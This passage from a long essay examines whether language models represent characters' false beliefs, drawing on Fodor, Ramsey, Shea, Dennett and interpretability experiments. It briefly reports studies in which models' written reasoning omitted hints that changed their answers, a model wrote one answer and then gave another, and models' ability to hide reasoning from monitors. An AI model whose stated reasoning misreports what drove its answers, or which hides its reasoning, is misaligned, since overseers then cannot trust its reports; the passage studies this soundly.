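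The lens would also have trouble identifying a belief attribution, because it gives a list of separate tokens, which doesn't show who thinks what. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe an extension that produces short phrases instead. They also cite a finding that a model uses the same directions for an emotion whether the emotion belongs to the user, a character or the assistant. The value slot that Steele and colleagues found raises a similar problem, because it carries a colour but not who holds the belief about it.

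A version of the Spanish experiment could test beliefs directly. Suppose Sally hears rain on the roof and goes down to a windowless cellar. While she is there, the rain turns to snow. We could ask the model what Sally thinks the weather is like, or have it continue "On her way out, Sally picked up her". Without any intervention, it should answer "rainy" and continue with "umbrella". We could then swap the direction for "rain" with the one for "sun" at the end of each prompt.

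If the model answered "sunny" but still gave Sally an umbrella, it would be using one source of information to report her belief and another to predict her actions, much as the three-year-olds seem to. If it gave her sunglasses, the report and the prediction would depend on the same verbalizable representation. In either case, it should still answer "snow" when asked about the actual weather.

### Writing the belief down

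A reasoning model may write "She thinks it is in the basket" before it answers. The sentence then becomes part of the model's input, and attention can retrieve information from it at every later token. It meets Dennett's conditions for explicit representation because it is physically present in the system, it has a meaning in English, and attention gives the model a way to read it. It also has separate words for the holder of the belief, the attitude and the place. No one has shown that any single state in a model's activations represents these three separately.

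One could object that the sentence isn't the model's own representation, since a user could have typed the same words into the prompt. Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar question in 1998, using the hypothetical case of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he relies on it as other people rely on their own memories. On this view, text that a model writes and rereads could be part of the system that represents Sally's belief. If only the network counts as the system, the sentence is an input, and the question is whether the network forms a representation of her belief as it reads.

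Text in an answer can control what a model writes next, even if the model would not have chosen that text. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of some of Sonnet 4.5's answers, choosing an option that conflicted with a preference the model had expressed earlier. In 88 percent of cases, the model went on to argue for that option, although the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. A written sentence may therefore not match what the model's activations represent.

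### Does the model use what it wrote?

Yuling Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 how much a written belief can help a model predict behaviour. In one of their stories, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, not knowing that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always recognised what characters like Mary didn't know, but it predicted their behaviour correctly only 49.5 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to about 83 percent when Gu and colleagues reminded it of its own answer about what the character knew, and to 93.5 percent when they also prompted it to reason step by step about the character's mental state. GPT-4o could report the belief, but often didn't use it until the belief was in the text. The three-year-olds showed the opposite pattern, because their looking was more accurate than their answers.

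Other studies show that a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Similarly, a model could write a sensible sentence about Sally when something else in the prompt had already determined its answer.

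A model can also write the right conclusion and then not act on it. Gurnee and colleagues mention a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24. It wrote that it would now give 24, but then gave 48 as its final answer.

Written reasoning seems to matter more when a model can't do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding their reasoning when a task was hard enough to require writing it out. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing verbalizable representations harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to school maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it didn't. They suggest that the text held results the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

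A current model can probably find the answer to a story as simple as Sally's without writing anything first, so the sentence about her belief may be redundant. The model is more likely to need the intermediate beliefs it has written down when the question is what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks.

An investigator could test this with a version of the story in which the marble ends up in a drawer. They would change "basket" to "box" in the model's sentence about Sally's belief, then let the model continue. If it predicts that Sally will look in the box and be surprised to find it empty, the sentence is functioning as a representation of her belief. But the model might follow the altered sentence even if it would have reached the right answer without one. The investigator should therefore also delete the sentence and prevent the model from writing a replacement. If the answer stays the same,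 the model didn't need the sentence, even though it could read it.

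## Does implicit or tacit content satisfy representationalist criteria?

A sentence that a model writes and relies on, or a state in its activations, can be a vehicle for representing Sally's belief. A system with neither vehicle might still answer every question about Sally correctly, because its records imply the answers or its weights produce them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system represents what she believes.

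### The argument from missing vehicles

The case against tacit content takes three steps:

1. To attribute a belief to an agent, a system must have a state with the content "this agent believes that p".
2. A system that holds information about the agent's belief only tacitly has no state with that content.
3. Therefore, a system that holds this information only tacitly does not attribute a belief to the agent.

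Someone with a purely behavioural criterion will reject step 1, because it applies the representationalist criterion to a single belief. People who accept the representationalist criterion can still disagree about how much it requires. Ryder ranks notions of representation by how much inner structure they require. The weakest says that a system has a representation whenever it is true that the system believes, wants or perceives something. A "thin" notion adds that an identifiable state of the system must make this true. A stricter notion adds that the same content must be able to combine with different attitudes, as when John believes, hopes or fears that the sun is bright. The strictest requires the state to have parts that recombine, as words do in sentences.

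The value slot that Steele and colleagues found meets some of the third notion's requirements, because it can supply "blue" either as Anna's view of the cup or as its real colour. But step 1 also requires something to represent that Anna thinks the cup is blue. The value slot and the router can meet this requirement only if two states may jointly represent her belief.

Step 2 seems true by definition, since tacit information has no separate vehicle. It is also true of the network's weights, which are the same whether or not Sally sees the marble move. Dennett's elevator is a harder case. Something in it, such as the position of a switch, must differ between workdays and weekends, or it couldn't run different programs. Since the switch varies with the day and controls what the elevator does, we could say it represents the day. Likewise, a network that answers differently depending on whether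 Sally saw the move must be in different states as it processes the two stories. To defend step 2, one has to show that none of the differences between these states has Sally's belief as its content, which requires a theory of content as well as a definition of "tacit".

The conclusion is also only about whether a system attributes a belief on a particular occasion, whereas a theory of mind is a capacity. Someone in a dreamless sleep attributes no beliefs to anybody, but she still has a theory of mind. Similarly, the event log program forms a state for Sally's belief only when somebody asks about it. The argument would deny a theory of mind only to a system that never forms such states.

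Implicit content raises the same issue. According to step 1, if a system's records imply what Sally thinks, the system attributes that belief to her only once it draws the conclusion. Whether the information was implicit beforehand makes no difference by itself.

### Fodor on thoughts and the rules of thought

Jerry Fodor held a view close to step 1. Chandler quotes the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation" from Fodor's 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. Intentional causation is causation by a state that has content, as when someone's belief that it is raining leads them to take an umbrella.

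Fodor's defence of this claim includes a reply to Dennett's example of the chess program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor recognised that the program seemed to be acting on a belief about its queen that it didn't represent anywhere, rather than on one it might form later. The standard reply relies on the earlier distinction between a computation's rules, which can be tacit, and the data it operates on, which must be explicit because a machine can't transform a symbol it doesn't contain.

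In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that an engineer could hard-wire an entire program if it didn't need to examine or modify itself. They complained that supporters of neural networks kept misdescribing their position. Defenders of symbolic models, they said, had never agreed that regular behaviour must come from explicit rules, and had argued for decades about which rules, if any, the mind represents explicitly.

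On this view, the principle that people keep their old beliefs when they miss a change can be tacit, because it is a rule for getting from one thought to another. But "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is a thought, so the system must represent it explicitly for it to cause the prediction that she will look in the basket.

Fodor accepted that we can attribute beliefs a person has never considered, but denied that these dispositional beliefs explain what anyone does. For example, you probably believe that your dentist thinks Paris is bigger than a teacup, although you have never thought about it. Chandler reports that Fodor drew a comparison with the word "water". People used it for many liquids before chemists discovered that H₂O was responsible for quenching thirst, and its other uses now seem derivative. For Fodor, explicit internal states are the ones that explain behaviour. If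 Sally's belief could be inferred from an event log but hasn't been, the log would represent that belief only in the derivative sense.

He also didn't think that every explicit symbol is enough for a belief. A computer that multiplies two numbers manipulates many ones and zeros that correspond to nothing we would call a thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symbol gives a system a belief only if the whole system stands in the right relation to it. But this extra condition concerns whether a system has its own beliefs about Sally, and the representationalist criterion doesn't require the system to have any.

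### Ramsey on what a representation has to do

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) asks what an inner state has to do to deserve the name "representation". He calls this the *job description challenge*. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure is a pump, but when asked how it works, can say only that it absorbs a chemical. We would reply that she has described a sponge. Similarly, someone who claims that an inner state is a representation should be able to explain how it functions as one, and how its content is relevant to what it does.

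Tacit representation does badly on this test. Ramsey complains that many researchers will describe any architecture that produces an ability as implicitly representing the system's know-how, which makes it almost impossible to propose a mechanism that doesn't involve representation. He compares them to Copernicus, who kept the spheres that had carried the stars around the earth, even though the stars stood still in his system. If every circuit that gets the Sally story right tacitly represents a principle about belief, then saying so adds nothing to a description of the circuit and its answers.

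Davies's account of tacit knowledge partly answers this complaint. A network can give the right answers without the common mechanism he requires, so the claim that it has tacit knowledge is not trivial. But Ramsey could accept that a network with this mechanism is organised differently from one without it, and still deny that either represents the principle. A single valve that controls a hundred pipes is organised differently from a hundred separate valves, but that doesn't make it a representation of anything.

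Ramsey also applies his test to states that many people would call explicit. He uses the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between *icons*, which resemble what they stand for, as a map does; *indices*, which have a causal or lawlike connection to it, as tree rings do to a tree's age; and *symbols*, which depend on convention. Ramsey argues that only icons have a counterpart that can function as a representation inside a mechanism, where there is no mind to interpret it. He doesn't think a state plays a representational role if it is a causal relay, merely responding to some condition and triggering the next step.

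### Shea on relations that a system exploits

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, more readily counts states that track conditions in the world as representations. He describes mental representations as physical things with meaning, and he explains that meaning through relations between inner states and the world, such as a correlation or a match in structure. Roughly, a system exploits such a relation if the relation helps to explain how the system does what natural selection or learning has shaped it to do. The state then represents the condition that figures in this explanation.

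Training shapes a language model to predict text. Suppose that a direction in its activations varies with what a character believes, that later layers read this direction, and that this is why the model correctly predicts that she will walk to the basket. On Shea's account, the direction would probably represent her belief. The direction might also correlate with the story's length, but that correlation wouldn't explain why the prediction succeeds.

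A correlation with what a character last saw is harder to exclude, because test stories rarely separate what she saw from what she believes. But a model's training text is much more varied and includes people who learn things from letters and rumours. If the direction changes in those cases too, its correlation with belief explains successes that a correlation with what people saw can't.

Shea mentions a similar dispute about whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track behaviour. He notes that such disputes often concern more than what a creature responds to and how it is disposed to behave, so he thinks researchers need a theory of content.

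Sally is fictional, so she has no beliefs for a network's state to correlate with. The natural fix is to say that the state correlates with what the text implies she believes. Its content would then be something like "in this story, Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", which is also roughly what a human reader represents.

Shea largely sets aside beliefs and desires to concentrate on simpler states, such as those that help someone avoid collisions while walking down a street. His theory could therefore support the claim that a network represents Sally's belief without implying that the network believes anything about her. It offers much less support for the claim that the network represents her belief only tacitly, because fixed weights can't correlate with what a character in one particular story believes.

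### Dennett on patterns of behaviour

Dennett would reject step 1. He distinguished tacit from explicit representation, but he didn't think having a belief depends on either. As Ryder explains, Dennett thought we could predict what an object will do from physical laws, from its design, or from what it believes and wants. He called the third method the *intentional stance*, and thought it legitimate where it gives simpler or more accurate predictions than the other two. It helps a great deal with a dog, but adds nothing with a thermostat, because we can predict a thermostat's behaviour just as well from its design.

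For a language model, the claim is that the model thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Someone who accepts this can predict what the model will say about where Sally will look, what she will tell a friend and how she will react to the empty basket, without knowing anything about attention heads. If such predictions hold up across many unfamiliar stories, Dennett's view implies that the claim is true, even if the model computes each answer in a different way.

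The main objection comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 argument about reasons and causes. A person can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Davidson thought that only a causal connection could distinguish the reason she acted on from one she merely had. Similarly, if the model has no state that represents Sally's belief, "it answered 'basket' because it knew what she thought" doesn't identify a cause of the answer. Dennett could reply that we still learn something important from this explanation, such as that the model would have answered "box" if Sally had seen the marble move. That is useful to know, but it is true of every program that passes the test, and the representationalist wants to know how those programs differ.

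Chandler tries to defend tacit belief without relying on internal causes. He begins with a trait that works properly only in certain circumstances. If the organism has no state whose function is to adjust the trait to whether those circumstances hold, he counts it as tacitly believing that they hold. (Planets don't tacitly believe Kepler's laws, on this view, because their movements don't have a function.)

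A circuit for false-belief stories works only if people generally keep their beliefs until they learn otherwise. If nothing in the model checks whether they do, Chandler's account implies that the model tacitly believes it. But the circuit must adjust to whether Sally was in the room, so the model needs states that vary with her situation. Even on this account, which defends tacit belief, the general principle is a much better candidate for tacit belief than the attribution of a specific belief to Sally.

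### The parity argument

People's general knowledge of other minds also seems to be tacit. Many philosophers and psychologists think that we understand each other using a theory, often called *folk psychology*, that relates beliefs and desires to perception and action, but few of us could state this theory. If people have a theory of mind even though their general knowledge is tacit, then tacit general knowledge can't disqualify a language model from having one.

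This argument is complicated by the different meanings of "tacit". *Folk Psychology and Tacit Theories*, by Jackson, Mason and Stich, discusses what folk psychology is. Stich and Ian Ravenscroft had earlier distinguished six answers. Four of them treat folk psychology as an internally represented body of knowledge that we use to attribute mental states and predict behaviour, but differ on how the mind stores it. The brain could store such a theory as explicitly as a computer stores a file, even if we can't discover its contents by introspection. The theory would then be tacit in the sense that we can't state it, but explicit on Dennett's definition. A critic could therefore argue that people do have an explicit theory, and demand that a model have one too.

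Jackson uses "implicit theory" in a different sense, which he explains by comparing folk psychology to grammar. Speakers can classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, and grammarians found the pattern by asking about examples, without studying anyone's brain. Jackson accepts that something in the brain must explain this ability, but treats that explanation as a separate matter. For example, the brain locates a sound partly by using differences in phase between the two ears, but a person who says where a sound came from isn't saying anything about phase. Mason and Stich doubt that Jackson can distinguish these two kinds of implicit theory in the way he needs to.

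If Jackson is right, the parity argument doesn't depend on how brains store folk psychology. We credit people with a theory of mind without waiting for neuroscientists to find a neural vehicle for its general principles. If there turned out to be none, we would hardly conclude that people had never understood each other. Simulation theorists doubt that we mainly rely on a theory. They think we predict what others will do by imagining ourselves in their place and using our own decision-making, but they don't deny that we attribute beliefs. It would be odd to require an explicit theory of a model when we don't require one of people.

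One reply to the parity argument is that people also attribute particular beliefs to others. We can think that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, remember this the next day, and feel sorry for her. The parity argument concerns only the general principles, so it doesn't show that a model does anything similar.

That is correct, but people don't always form these attributions in advance. The experiments that Butterfill and Apperly review suggest that adults work out some beliefs only when asked, so doing the same shouldn't disqualify a model. People may also respond sensibly to someone's false belief without ever attributing it. A driver who sees a man step into the road while looking at his phone will brake, perhaps without forming the thought that he believes the road is clear. We might say she attributed no belief to him, but we wouldn't say she lacks a theory of mind. The reply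 therefore counts against a model only if it never forms particular attributions, even when answering a question that calls for one.

### Tracking beliefs without representing them as beliefs

A model might also represent a simpler relation than belief between Sally, the marble and the basket, which Butterfill and Apperly call *registration*. Roughly, a person registers an object at a place if she encountered it there and hasn't encountered it anywhere else since. A system that represents registrations, and expects people to act as if objects are where they register them, will correctly predict that Sally will look in the basket.

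Registration relates a person to an object and a place. A belief relates a person to a proposition, and so can depend on how she thinks of the object. Suppose Sally sees a clown go into a tent. Later she sees her teacher in the car park and doesn't realise that he was the clown. She most recently encountered this man in the car park, so a system that tracks only registrations will wrongly expect her to look for the clown there, when she thinks he is still in the tent. Butterfill and Apperly expect such systems to fail when a false belief is about identity. Registration also can't capture a belief that isn't about any particular object, such as Sally's belief that there are no marbles left.

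So a model could have the required vehicle but the wrong content. Its later layers might read a state that changes with what Sally has encountered but doesn't represent her as believing anything. The clown story is a useful test because a model that consistently gets such stories right can't be relying on registration alone.

### Four standards for belief representations

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein considered a related problem in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They asked when an internal state of a language model counts as representing something the *model* believes, and proposed four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. With some changes, the standards also apply to beliefs that a model attributes to someone else:

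| Standard | For the model's own beliefs | For beliefs it attributes to Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The states mostly match the facts, where we would expect the model to know them | The states mostly match what Sally believes, even where she is wrong |
| Coherence | The states fit together logically | The states give a consistent account of what Sally believes |
| Uniformity | The model encodes truth in the same way across subjects | The model encodes beliefs in the same way across characters, subjects and ways of learning something |
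| Use | The states affect what the model outputs | The states affect what the model predicts Sally will do, say and feel |

The accuracy standard changes most obviously. A state that always tracked the marble's actual location would always meet the original version but would fail the new one whenever Sally was wrong about where the marble was.

Coherence needs a subtler change. If c(p) is the model's own confidence that p is true, then coherence requires

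c(p) + c(not p) = 1.

We can't simply require the same of the confidence a model attributes to Sally, because she may be incoherent. A model that correctly represented her as believing two contradictory things would break the rule. But it shouldn't represent her both as believing something and as not believing it.

The model also has to distinguish lacking a belief from believing the opposite. When Bob can't see Carla fill the cup, he doesn't think it contains coffee, but he doesn't necessarily think it contains something else. Attributing a confidence of 0.5 to him wouldn't fully capture this either, because he could have considered the question and be undecided, or he could never have thought about it.

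Uniformity matters because a probe can work well on one kind of sentence and badly on another. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth often failed on negated statements. A probe for Sally's beliefs should also be tested on negations, such as "Sally doesn't think the marble is in the box". The use standard is also demanding. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a probe could decode the character's belief along one direction, but pushing activations in that direction did very little by itself.

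These standards apply to states an investigator can identify, so purely tacit content can't meet them. They aren't an argument against tacit content, and Dennett could reject them as conditions on attributing beliefs for the same reason he would reject step 1.

### Four cases

The table applies these positions to four systems that answer "basket", to judge whether each system attributes a belief to Sally. The verdicts are derived from general views, most of which predate current language models.

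| Position | A direction that varies with her belief and that later layers read | Event records, with her belief derived on demand | A rule embodied in the weights, with no state for her belief | Memorised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Contested | Yes, once it derives a structured state | No | No |
| Ramsey | Contested | Contested | No | No |
| Shea | Probably | Probably, once it derives a state that it uses | No | No |
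| Dennett | Yes, if it succeeds widely | Yes, if it succeeds widely | Yes, if it succeeds widely | No |
| Butterfill and Apperly | Depends on whether the content is belief or registration | Depends on whether the content is belief or registration | No, though it can track her belief | No |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, adapted | Yes, to the degree that it meets them | The same, once derived | No | No |

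It is uncertain whether Fodor would have counted the direction as a representation of a belief, because he held that thoughts have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that we don't find people who can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned a language from a phrase book, though, might be able to say one and not the other. They explained the difference by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts. A direction that merely switches between "basket" and "box" has no part that stands for Sally or for thinking.

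Paul Smolensky proposed a way for vectors to have such parts. Suppose r₁ and r₂ stand for the roles "who thinks it" and "what she thinks", while f₁ and f₂ stand for Sally and the marble's being in the basket. A network could combine them as

T = r₁ ⊗ f₁ + r₂ ⊗ f₂,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. If r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying T by r₁ gives back f₁. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that f₁ isn't actually present in T in the way that the word "Sally" is present in a sentence, so it can't cause anything. This objection seems weak if a later component reads T along r₁, because that component then responds to f₁ and to nothing else in T. But we would still need evidence that a language model encodes belief attributions in this form.

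Ramsey would ask whether the direction is more than a causal relay. The case for calling it a representation would be stronger if it belonged to a larger structure that the model used as a stand-in for the situation, as people use a map. Event records have a better claim to be representations of this kind, since a record of who put what where can resemble a map of the story. But they map the events rather than Sally's belief, and if the model then derives her belief as a single passing state, that state might again be only a relay.

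The condition "once derived" is hard to apply to real models. When Llama answers a question about what Bob thinks is in the cup, it forms a state that selects "the second drink", but apparently no state that means Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Since the question was about Bob's belief, we could say that this state and the words of the question together represent his belief. However, if the model uses the same kind of state to answer a question about what the cup really contains, the state's content is more likely to be "the answer is the second drink". On Shea's account, that content would explain the model's success with both questions.

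Dennett disagrees with the others most clearly about the rule in the weights, but perhaps few systems that succeed across a wide range of cases are so purely tacit. Ryder describes Andy Clark's idea that some tasks are "representation-hungry", either because the system must respond to something absent or because it must respond to something that takes many superficially different forms. Absence is less of a problem for a transformer than for an animal, because the words of the story remain available to attention. But recognising the many ways a character can miss a change is a task of the second kind, and a network that treats them alike probably converts them into a common state first.

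That common state would represent only that Sally missed the change, and a rule in the weights could produce "basket" directly from it. A separate state for her belief becomes more useful when the network must also predict what she will say, whether she will be surprised and what Anne could do to mislead her. Success across such predictions is therefore some evidence against the purely tacit case, although it doesn't rule it out.

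Everyone in the table rejects memorised answers, but most do so because a stored answer to a particular text doesn't have Sally's belief as its content. Dennett has to rely on the fact that a list of stored answers fails when someone changes a sentence in the story. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that avoids such failures by storing a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. He thought it would obviously have no intelligence, however well it behaved. A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build such a list for stories about beliefs, since even 20-sentence stories with only 100 choices for each sentence would require 10⁴⁰ entries. But if the list did exist, a purely behavioural criterion would imply that it understood Sally, unless Dennett added a condition on how a system produces its answers.
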